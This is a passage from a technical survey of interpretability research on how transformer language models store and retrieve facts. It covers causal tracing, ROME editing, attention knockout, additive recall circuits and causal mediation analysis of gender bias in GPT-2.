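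*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact and layer, it compared the causal tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit, measured as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. Tracing often pointed to layers outside the range of 4 to 9 that editing methods usually target in this model.

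At layer 6, the default for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions predicting edit success, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Knowing which layers are good for editing in general therefore helps predict whether an edit will succeed, but knowing where tracing locates a particular fact adds almost nothing.

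This may be partly because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But that can't be the whole explanation, since Hase and colleagues found much the same with fine-tuning, other measures of success, GPT-2 XL and a second dataset.

They also changed the goal of the edit to test whether tracing was more useful for something other than inserting a false fact. In separate experiments, they erased the true fact, strengthened it, or trained the model to give the answer it had given when the subject was noisy. Finally, they trained it to give the true answer even with noise on the subject, which is the task closest to causal tracing. Tracing was most useful for this last goal, but across all the goals and editing methods it never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

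Hase and colleagues argue that tracing measures where activations carry information about a fact, not where a change to the weights will alter the answer. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. An edit in one layer may override what several other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This explanation fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but if it is right, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model originally stored the fact.

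Niu and colleagues accept the mismatch but reject the suggestion that understanding a mechanism may not help to control it. They argue that ROME edits only MLP weights, although tracing also implicates attention, and that better editing would require understanding the whole circuit. They have not yet shown that editing based on the whole circuit works.

Tracing does support the importance of the last subject token. Hase and colleagues note that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. They add that this evidence would be more convincing with a comparison for individual facts, like the one they made for layers.

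### Noise, substitution and wording

The peak in the MLP layers also depends on how researchers corrupt the subject. Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of noise and found similar patterns as long as the noise was strong enough. Zhang and Nanda instead used 145 pairs of prompts in which they swapped the subject for a similar one, replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, for example. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP peak near layer 16 was two to five times as high with noise as with substitution, where it hardly stood out.

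Part of the difference may arise because noise produces activations that the model never encounters with ordinary text. Restoring a clean activation could then repair general damage as well as bring back the fact. Zhang and Nanda's direct evidence for such damage comes from the task of choosing between two names, where noise disrupted an early attention head. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, substitution gave the sharper peak. They also found that restoring several adjacent MLP layers together produces a more pronounced peak than restoring them separately and adding the effects.

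Rewording the prompt can also move the peak. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three prompts linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris gave peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20. This is a single fact, but it illustrates why it is hard to choose one layer to edit, as methods such as ROME must.

### Other architectures

Mamba is a useful test because it has no MLP layers or attention. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied causal tracing to a Mamba model and to Pythia, a transformer of the same size (2.8 billion parameters). They corrupted prompts by substituting a different subject instead of adding noise, for example replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé in a prompt about which sport he played.

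Across 400 facts, causal tracing found an early site at the last subject token and a late site at the end of the prompt in Mamba, as in transformers. The output of Mamba's state space component mattered only at the late site, much like attention. MLPs in Pythia mattered strongly only at the early site, but no Mamba component showed this pattern. The matrix that produces each Mamba layer's final output was important at both sites. ROME edits to this matrix worked best, and they succeeded over a wide range of layers. Mamba therefore recalls facts at similar positions to transformers but doesn't divide the work between components in the same way. The Pythia result also shows that the early MLP site can appear when causal tracing is done without noise.

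Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the early site arises because these models read from left to right and can't recognise the subject until the end of its name. However, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early MLP site in LLaDA and Dream, which learn to fill in masked words using text on both sides. Reading from left to right may encourage the pattern, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. In models that take spoken input, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found the largest effect at the first word of the subject instead, although middle-layer MLPs were again important in the part of the model that processes language.

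Transformers also differ from one another in which layers matter most for recalling facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts for each model. Restoring activations at the last subject token had the largest effects in early MLP layers for most GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models derived from Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects, and in the smaller of these models they stood out more than the MLPs.

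A second test gave a different result. The researchers restored the residual stream but held either the attention or the MLP output at its corrupted value in the layers where that output's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much this reduced the AIE.

| Model | Attention held at corrupted value | MLP held at corrupted value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
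| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, MLPs mattered most in every model, including Qwen. In a third test, Choe and colleagues set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's 50 top words were related to the subject. Removing early attention substantially reduced this number in Qwen, so they conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in attention. They consider the second test unreliable for attention because information can take other routes when one layer is blocked.

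But early attention may matter for another reason, because it has to bring the earlier tokens of a name to the last one before the model can recognise the subject. Removing it would then prevent recall even if an MLP stored the fact. Meng and colleagues suggested something similar when they saw stronger early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL for combining the tokens. The number of layers can't fully explain it, since Choe and colleagues found no such effect in some other models with few layers. Results also varied within model families, as early attention had a large effect in GPT-2 Large and removing it reduced recall in LLaMA-3.2-3B.

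### Facts spread over several layers

The view that MLPs are the main store of facts is still common. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), for example, cites the studies of neurons and editing as strong evidence for it. But recent work makes it less likely that each fact is stored in a single place. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers have to process a subject before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can give the right attribute.

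Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". They first look for the earliest layer after which the subject needs no further processing. To do this, they copy the subject's activations from one layer into all later layers and check whether the model still answers "German". In the example, this works from layer 9.

They then test which layers before that point can be skipped. They pass the output of one chosen layer directly to the next chosen layer, and fill the layers in between with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still outputs "German", the skipped layers were not needed for that answer. In the example, jumping straight to layer 5 fails, but jumping to layer 4 and then to layer 8 works. The search skips as many layers as possible at each step.

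For most facts, the model needed several layers, often not adjacent. The necessary processing usually ended in the early to middle layers, which agrees with causal tracing. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that could produce the answer, usually deeper and longer than the first. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains why tracing and editing disagree. An edit can succeed by changing any necessary step in the processing of the subject, even if the model stores the fact elsewhere.

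This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by editing the layers they found. The alternative sets also show what the model can do when researchers redirect its activations, which may differ from what it does on an ordinary prompt. Because the method keeps or skips whole layers, it cannot separate the facts an MLP supplies from the work attention does in the same layer.

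## How a fact is read out: subject enrichment and attention heads

Causal tracing locates activations that carry information about a fact, but it doesn't show how that information reaches the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues investigated this in 2023 and proposed that the model first gathers many facts about the subject, then extracts the one needed to complete the prompt. Later studies mostly support the first step but differ on how the model selects the right fact.

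### Blocking the flow of information

The method is attention knockout. To stop the last position i from using a token at position j, the researchers set

score(i, j) = −∞

in every attention head over a window of consecutive layers. The softmax turns this score into a weight of zero, and the weights on the other positions grow so that they still sum to one. If the probability of the answer then falls, the last position needed something that it normally gets from that token in those layers.

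Geva and colleagues used windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information that one layer cannot pass on may get through in the next. They used only CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. The results therefore describe successful recall, and wrong answers could arise differently.

Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60% of its original value. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation thus reaches the last position before information about the subject. Blocking only the last subject token typically lowered the probability by 50–100%, while blocking all the other subject tokens usually did not lower it.

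The 60% figure is partly due to the subject often coming first in the prompt, because blocking attention to the first token in these models lowers the answer's probability whatever that token is. When the researchers left the first token visible, blocking the rest of the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%, but the two peaks remained in the same order.

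Knockout can also miss information that reaches the last position indirectly. If the position of "owned" has already received information about Beats Music in an early layer, the last position can get it from there even when its attention to the subject is blocked.

### Enriching the subject

To see what the subject's last token contains, Geva and colleagues projected its residual stream onto the vocabulary at each layer and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which fit less well.

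The attributes rate measures this on a larger scale. It is the share of the top 50 tokens that appear in a set of candidate tokens for the subject. To build each set, the researchers collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject and removed common words and word fragments, which left more than 1,000 candidates on average. The rate measures whether tokens are related to the subject, not whether the model holds true facts about it.

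| Vector | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the subject's token embeddings | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Best single token embedding of the subject | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Residual stream at the last subject token, upper layers | Close to 50% | Close to 50% |

The model therefore adds most of these associations after the embedding layer, a process Geva and colleagues call subject enrichment. To find its source in GPT-2 XL, they set the outputs of ten consecutive sublayers to zero at the last subject token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing early MLP outputs lowered the rate by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

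This fits the view of MLPs as memories, but Choe and colleagues found in similar tests that early attention also mattered in most of the Qwen models they tried.

Answering one question also seems to require less processing of the subject than the rising attributes rate suggests. Hochman and colleagues found that, on average, Llama 3.1 8B could give the right attribute with no further processing of the subject after about layer 5 of 32. In Qwen3 8B, the average was layer 8 of 36. The later layers may add associations needed to answer other questions.

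Their experiments also suggest that, for many facts, later tokens also use earlier, less complete versions of the subject, from before the model has finished enriching it. They took the subject's activations from the layer where the attribute first became available and supplied them to all later layers, while the earlier layers received activations from a different subject. Llama failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. The other subject may have interfered, but failures were still common (37.0% and 62.7%) when every layer received the original subject's activations from that same layer.

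### Extracting the attribute

A subject representation contains many associations, and different prompts about the same subject need different ones, as with "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music was founded in". Geva and colleagues suspected that attention in the upper layers extracts the right one. To test this, they projected each attention sublayer's output at the last position onto the vocabulary and counted an extraction event whenever the top token was the model's final answer.

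At least one such event occurred in the attention outputs for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with only 31.3% and 41.0% for the MLP outputs. The next table shows how the attention figure changed when knockout limited what the last position could attend to.

| The last position can attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
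| The subject only | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| The last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| The first token only | 0% | 0% |

Extraction thus depends on both the subject and the rest of the prompt, and it involves more than copying the subject's strongest association. In extraction events, the attribute ranked on average about 1,000th in the projection of the subject's vector, and the attention output raised it to first.

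Extraction also depends on enrichment. In a patching test, the researchers gave later attention sublayers the subject's vectors from an early layer instead of the current ones, which lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same with the other tokens had less effect. Those tokens need little processing after the first layer. In GPT-2 XL, the extraction rate was 0.05 when the sublayers received only the embeddings for those tokens, and 0.59 when they received the vectors from the first layer.

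For the Beats Music prompt, the proposed mechanism has three steps.

1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at "Music" with associations. One neuron that contributes strongly there, in layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, promotes "Technology", "Apple", "iPod" and "cloud".
2. Attention brings information about "is owned by" to the last position, at "by".
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at "by" use the relation to query the vector at "Music", and add "Apple" to the residual stream.

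Some heads seem to store facts as well as move them. The product of a head's value and output matrices determines which output tokens the head promotes for a given input token. The researchers checked whether this product maps any token of the subject to the attribute. For example, one head in GPT-2 XL maps "iPod" to "Apple". They found a head of this kind for 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the mappings were spread over 150 heads. This check only approximates what a head does, because in the real model the head receives the enriched vector, not the token's embedding. Still, the result is evidence against the view that only MLPs store facts.

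The definition of an extraction event requires a single attention sublayer to rank the answer first, so it would miss an answer that ranks first only because many weaker contributions add up. This could account for some of the 32% of prompts in GPT-2 XL that have no extraction event.

### Adding up partial evidence

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that models usually recall facts by this kind of addition. They studied 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b. Each prompt has two groups of plausible but wrong answers. In this example, words like "Rome" and "ancient" fit the subject, words like "Spain" and "Egypt" fit the relation, and only "Italy" fits both.

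To measure where each contribution comes from, they split the output of every attention head by the position it attends to. Let w(i, j) be the weight that a head at the last position i gives to position j. Let V and O be its value and output matrices, and u(t) the vector that converts the residual stream into the logit of token t. Apart from normalisation, position j contributes

w(i, j) u(t) · [O V x(j)]

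to that logit through this head. Adding these terms over the subject's tokens, and separately over the relation's, shows which part of the prompt made the head favour t. The researchers distinguish four mechanisms.

- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They raise attributes of the subject, including irrelevant ones. For example, a subject head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan comes from.
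- Relation heads show the opposite ratio. They raise many possible answers to the question, such as a range of countries, without favouring the right one.
- Mixed heads draw on both, and usually favour the right answer.
- MLPs at the last position raise many answers that fit the relation, much as relation heads do.

The following example uses three candidates for the Colosseum prompt. All the numbers are invented.

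| Contribution to the logit (invented) | Italy | Spain | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Relation heads | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MLPs | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 7.5 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

The subject heads alone would rank Rome highest, and the relation heads or the MLPs alone would rank Spain highest. The mixed heads alone would rank Italy highest, but with only 58% of the probability among the three. With all four contributions combined, the softmax gives Italy 92%, because Italy is the only candidate that receives a strong contribution from every mechanism.

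The example also shows why the choice of measure matters. Removing the relation heads would reduce Italy's lead over Rome from 3.8 to 1.8, but a researcher who tracked only the difference between Italy and Spain would conclude that these heads do slight harm (2.0 − 2.2 = −0.2). Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for choosing between two names. Comparing one name with another shows how the model picks the right name, but not how it comes to predict a name at all.

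Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the answer's logit. The researchers also measured how much the loss increased when they removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the output. They left the mechanism's effects on other components in place, because later components can compensate for a missing head. The table shows four of the relations.

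| Relation | Original loss | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

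Removing the relation heads lowers the typical probability of the right answer from about 60% to under 2% for countries, but hardly changes it for macronutrients. All four mechanisms contribute, but their importance varies greatly between relations. The dataset is small (the macronutrient figures come from 11 prompts), and the researchers acknowledge that the boundaries between types of head are somewhat arbitrary.

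Chughtai and colleagues suggest that models add up the outputs of several shallow circuits because these are easier to learn than one precise circuit. They compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. A model could memorise the multiples of 6, or it could add 1 if the number is divisible by 2, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5. Only multiples of 6 then end up above zero. Small contributions to wrong answers do little harm, because the softmax magnifies the lead of the answer with the highest total.

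The account also offers a partial explanation of the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Training a model to enrich its representation of A, and an attention head to read B from it, does not teach the model to recall A when given B. ROME edits also work in only one direction.

### How does the relation select the answer?

A model could select an attribute by querying or by addition. Geva and colleagues propose that the last position queries the subject, in which case the relation changes what the heads extract. If the model instead adds evidence, a subject head can extract much the same information for every question, and the relation contributes separately. The knockout results fit both accounts, because blocking the relation's tokens would remove the query in the first and the relation heads' contributions in the second.

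Chughtai and colleagues looked for querying directly by giving Pythia-2.8b different questions about the same subject. A few heads attended to the subject more when the question was relevant to the facts they extract. For instance, one that extracts facts about countries attended more when the prompt asked for a country or city. But they found only a few such cases, all involving countries, and consider this mechanism relatively unimportant in their data.

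Subject and relation were less cleanly separated in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b. One head attended only to the relation's tokens but still promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head no longer favoured the right sport. The word "sport" had evidently picked up information about the athlete. Knockout at the last position cannot block this kind of indirect route, which may explain why Geva and colleagues still found some extraction when the last position could not attend to the subject.

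In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) propose a third account, in which attention passes on the subject's name and a later MLP turns the name into the answer, as if applying a function get_capital to "France". Their main experiment used GPT-2 small and 225 prompts, combining 15 countries with 15 wordings such as "As we all know, the capital of France is".

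The two heads with the largest positive effect on the answer were L9H8 (head 8 in layer 9) and L10H0. Both attended mainly to the country, and the more they attended to it, the more strongly their output pointed towards the country's name (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90). At the last position, the country's name became noticeable in layer 9, and the capital overtook it in layer 10, after the MLP.

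The output of that MLP did not resemble the country or the capital, so the researchers split it into a weighted sum of the layer's head outputs and the incoming residual stream, plus a constant vector. Within the plane defined by the output vectors of the two words, the constant pointed close to the direction from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.361 for the whole MLP output. In GPT-2 large, the corresponding constant had a similarity of 0.821.

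This supports a shift from countries towards capitals, but it explains less than the comparison with a function implies. The constant vector is the same for every prompt in the fit, so it can raise the scores of capitals in general but cannot specifically favor Paris for France and Rome for Italy. Something else must do that, and L9H8 is one candidate because its weights map many countries to their capitals, even when its input is just the country's embedding. On this reading, the MLP acts much like the MLPs in Pythia-2.8b, which raise the scores of all answers that fit the relation.

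Lv and colleagues also found that the last layer lowers the probability of the correct answer. Its attention heads promote common words such as "and", and its MLP pushes the output towards an average word. When the researchers suppressed both effects in GPT-2 small, the probability of the right capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. They suggest that models learn this behavior because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

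### Knowledge circuits

The studies so far examined components by type. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, instead searched for the set of connections that a model needs for one kind of knowledge. They set each connection in the graph of GPT-2 medium to zero in turn and deleted it if the log-probability of the answer barely fell. They then ran the remaining connections alone and checked whether the right answer was among the ten most probable tokens.

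The circuits kept less than 10% of the graph. On the facts used to build them, they scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.98 for the full model. On new facts, they scored 0.47, compared with 0.44 for the full model. Random circuits of the same size scored zero. Scores varied widely around these averages.

| Knowledge | Full model, new facts | Circuit, new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Language of a country | 0.16 | 0.75 |
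| Country of a landmark | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Capital of a country | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.93 | 0.13 |

Yao and colleagues suggest that a circuit can outperform the full model because deleting the other components removes noise. But the higher score could also come from measuring top-ten accuracy. A circuit that simply lists common languages will often have the right one among its top ten answers, even if it has lost the link between the language and the country. The capital circuit scored 1.00 on the facts used to build it, yet did no better than the full model on new ones. Top-ten accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the facts.

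Yao and colleagues also examine one fact more closely, "The official language of France is French". In layer 14, one head attends to the relation and outputs words like "language". Another, L14H7, attends to "France". Lv and colleagues propose that such a head passes on the subject's name, which should make "France" probable at the last position, but its probability stays near zero. The head's output already contains "French", so Yao and colleagues agree with Geva and colleagues that attention heads extract the answer. They disagree with Geva and colleagues about timing, because the answer's rank improves gradually through the early and middle layers and reaches first place after the MLP in layer 17 of 24.

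The circuit may also contain an example of querying. L14H7 receives its strongest input from an earlier relation head, L7H14, which outputs names of languages. L7H14 might determine what L14H7 extracts, but the researchers have not tested this.

| Study | Main model | What attention brings from the subject | What favours the right attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | The attribute | A query that depends on the relation |
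| Chughtai and colleagues | Pythia-2.8b | Several attributes of the subject | The sum with evidence from the relation |
| Lv and colleagues | GPT-2 small | The subject's name and some candidate answers | A later MLP |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | The attribute | An MLP that combines the outputs of several heads |

All four studies find that attention heads carry information from the subject to the last position, and that the relation helps determine the answer. The studies' disagreements may partly reflect their choice of model and fact. Head L9H8 both passes on names and maps them to capitals, so one head can fit two of the accounts. A direct comparison would run all the tests on the same prompts in the same model.

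Theoretical work shows that a transformer could select the attribute in several ways. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs one model in which attention copies all of a subject's attributes and an MLP picks the right one. Its other model has no MLP and selects by querying. Each relation has its own head, which attends to the subject only when the prompt contains that relation. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a one-layer model in which a relation head and a subject head jointly determine the answer, much as in additive recall. Since all these designs can give the right answers, accuracy alone is not enough to determine which one a trained model uses.

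*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the number of possible answers to a relation predicts how concentrated the relation's features are in individual heads. It also describes earlier work that isolated the relation's information at the last token and transplanted it into other prompts. This suggests the model represents the relation separately from the subject, which both querying and addition would require.

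Researchers have also used knowledge circuits to study wrong answers, which the knockout experiments excluded. For "The official currency of Malaysia is called", GPT-2 medium had built up support for both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" by layer 15. A head in that layer then extracted "Malaysian", and later layers did not correct it. In this one case, the model had the right information but failed to select it. According to *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), later work has used knowledge circuits to follow how models acquire facts during further training and to design new editing methods.

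### Facts that need two steps

Some questions combine two facts. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would first recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model has to produce "Austin" without writing the intermediate step. It could recall "Texas" internally first, or it could use a shortcut. For example, attention heads that read "Dallas" might raise the scores of Texan cities while heads that read "capital" raise the scores of capitals, giving Austin the highest total. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that such addition might explain these answers, but did not test it.

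Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. It used the method introduced in its companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which replaces the MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to approximate them. The researchers then trace which features of this replacement model contribute to one another and to the output, and draw the result as an attribution graph.

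The graph contained an internal step representing "Texas", which the researchers could manipulate. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model reached "Austin" from two ideas, "Texas" and "say a capital". The model first recalls the state, then adds evidence about the state to evidence about the kind of answer required, much as in the Colosseum example.

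To check that such steps matter, the researchers replaced the model's representation of "antonym" with that of "synonym" in a prompt asking for the opposite of "small", and the answer changed from "large" to "little". Such interventions are stronger evidence than the graph alone, because the graph describes a model that only approximates the original.

Yao and colleagues found signs of a less orderly process in smaller models. Their prompts included "The capital city of the home country of Thierry Mugler is". The model still gave the right capital when they removed the words that refer to the home country, which is the first step. They conclude that the model relies on the subject and the relation regardless of grammar. This doesn't establish that the model skips the country, though, since it might still recall France, Mugler's home country, before answering Paris.

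Editing the first fact gave a clearer sign of how the steps interact. After the researchers changed Mugler's home country from France to China, the model answered "China" when asked for the capital or currency of his home country. Before the edit, an attention head extracted the answer to the second step, but afterwards the same kind of head extracted "China". The edit had made the new country so prominent in the subject's representation that the model gave it as the final answer instead of using it to find the capital or currency.

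## Which components carry gender bias: causal mediation analysis

"The nurse said that" has no correct continuation, so Vig and colleagues measured how strongly a model prefers one pronoun to the other, then looked for the components through which the word "nurse" influences that preference. They used causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues later applied to facts, is based on that method.

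### Total, direct and indirect effects

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001, Pearl (2013) explains the idea with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. To isolate the direct effect, researchers would give the drug but keep each patient's aspirin at the level they would have taken without the drug. To isolate the indirect effect, they would withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. Doctors cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so they need extra assumptions to estimate these effects. But researchers can run a language model on both versions of a prompt and calculate the effects exactly.

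In the version for language models, changing a word in the prompt plays the part of the drug, and a neuron or attention head plays the part of the aspirin. The outcome is a measure of bias:

y = p(anti-stereotypical word) / p(stereotypical word)

For the nurse prompt, this is the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". A value of 1 means no preference, and a value below 1 means that the model follows the stereotype. The intervention replaces "nurse" with "man". For a profession such as "doctor", it inserts "woman", and "she" is the anti-stereotypical word. With z for the state of the mediator, the three effects are

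total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

natural direct effect = y(man, with z as for nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(nurse, with z as for man) / y(nurse) − 1

Vig and colleagues measure the indirect effect with a form of activation patching, copying activations from the "man" run into the "nurse" run. If this doubles the ratio of "he" to "she", the indirect effect is 1. They average each effect over many prompts.

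For the nurse prompt, the probabilities of "he" and "she" given earlier (in percent) yield

y(nurse) = 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14

y(man) = 31.5 / 2.4 ≈ 13.1

total effect ≈ 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Rounding only at the end gives 93.8, so changing the word makes the ratio about 95 times as large.

This number measures both bias and the model's correct preference for "he" after "man". A model with no stereotype about nurses would have y(nurse) = 1. If it still gave "he" 13.1 times the probability of "she" after "man", its total effect would be 12.1. On the logit scale, the two prompts differ by about 4.6, and 2.6 of that comes from the correct preference. The components that transmit the effect may therefore carry information about factual gender as well as the stereotype.

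### Two experimental designs

To study neurons, Vig and colleagues built the Professions dataset, 2,873 prompts that combine 17 templates, such as "The [profession] said that" and "The [profession] ran because", with 169 professions. They excluded words such as "actress" and "nun", whose gender is part of their meaning, when computing total effects. They changed neurons only at the position of the profession. A neuron here is one entry of the vector that the embedding or a layer produces at that position (768 per layer in GPT-2 small). The knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues are instead hidden units inside an MLP.

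To study attention, they used sentences from the Winobias and Winogender datasets, which test whether stereotypes affect how a system decides whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence mentions two people. In Winobias both are identified by occupation, while Winogender pairs an occupation with another participant, such as an accountant with a taxpayer, as *WinoPron* (2024) explains. One Winobias prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical continuation, "was caring", fits the nurse, and the alternative, "was screaming", fits the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he". The mediator is the set of attention weights from the pronoun to the other words, so the experiment tests the effect of changing where a head attends while keeping what it could copy from each position the same.

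This second design better separates stereotypes from factual gender. Both pronouns are grammatical in the sentence. A model that linked them to nurses and farmers equally would have a total effect near zero, unless it associated a continuation such as "was caring" with one of the pronouns.

The table shows the total effects in five versions of GPT-2. For the main Winobias and Winogender results, the researchers removed sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. This left 87 of the 160 Winobias sentences for GPT-2 small.

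| Model | Professions | Winobias, filtered | Winobias, all sentences | Winogender, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 130.9 | 0.118 | 0.012 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 small | 112.3 | 0.249 | 0.115 | 0.103 |
| GPT-2 medium | 115.9 | 0.774 | 0.474 | 0.322 |
| GPT-2 large | 96.9 | 0.751 | 0.427 | 0.364 |
| GPT-2 XL | 225.2 | 1.049 | 0.660 | 0.342 |

In a GPT-2 small with random weights, the effects were only 0.12 on Professions, 0.07 on Winobias and 0.05 on Winogender, so the models acquire the bias in training. Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias, perhaps because they imitate their training text more accurately. The Winobias figures support the conclusion about size with or without the filter, although filtering raises all of them. The Professions figures show no steady trend with size.

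They also report much larger effects for stereotypically female professions than for male ones (129.4 against 15.2 in GPT-2 small), and suggest this is because society has a narrower view of women's professions. The two labels may be swapped, in which case this explanation no longer applies. In every model, the overall average is so close to the average for the group with the larger effect that this group must supply more than 80% of the prompts, but their list classes only 29 of the 169 professions as female.

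### Sparsity

Vig and colleagues describe gender bias as sparse, meaning that a small part of the network is enough to produce the whole effect. In GPT-2 small, changing ten attention heads had as much effect on Winobias as changing all 144. They found these heads with a greedy search, which at each step adds the head that most increases the joint effect. The first six heads it selected were all in layers 4 and 5. In the distilled, medium and large models, 6–8% of heads were enough on Winobias and 4–5% on Winogender.

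In the nurse and farmer sentence, the three heads with the largest effects attend to different words. L5H10 attends to the person stereotypically linked to the pronoun, which is "nurse" after "she" and "farmer" after "he". L5H8 attends to the words that follow that person, and L4H6 attends to the other person. An earlier study had connected L5H10 with pronouns by inspecting its attention patterns.

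Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing them all, and 57% of those neurons were in the embedding or the first layer. The design guarantees that a small share will be enough, because replacing every entry of the embedding of "nurse" with the corresponding entry for "man" is the same as replacing the word. The 768 embedding entries, about 8% of the 9,984 in GPT-2 small, therefore produce the full total effect. The experiment shows that roughly half as many are enough if they are chosen well. Early layers also have an advantage because a change at the profession's position can affect later words through every layer above it.

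When a few components match the full effect, the others may still contribute, because their contributions can cancel. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, using a method that searches for the set of components with the largest joint effect. About half of the heads or neurons raised the measure and half lowered it. In GPT-2 small, a set of at most 15% of the neurons had an effect of 8,655 on the Professions dataset, compared with 112.3 from changing the word itself. The evidence of sparsity is stronger for attention heads. In GPT-2 small, the best 10% of heads had an effect of 0.111 on Winobias, and the best 40% had an effect of only 0.120.

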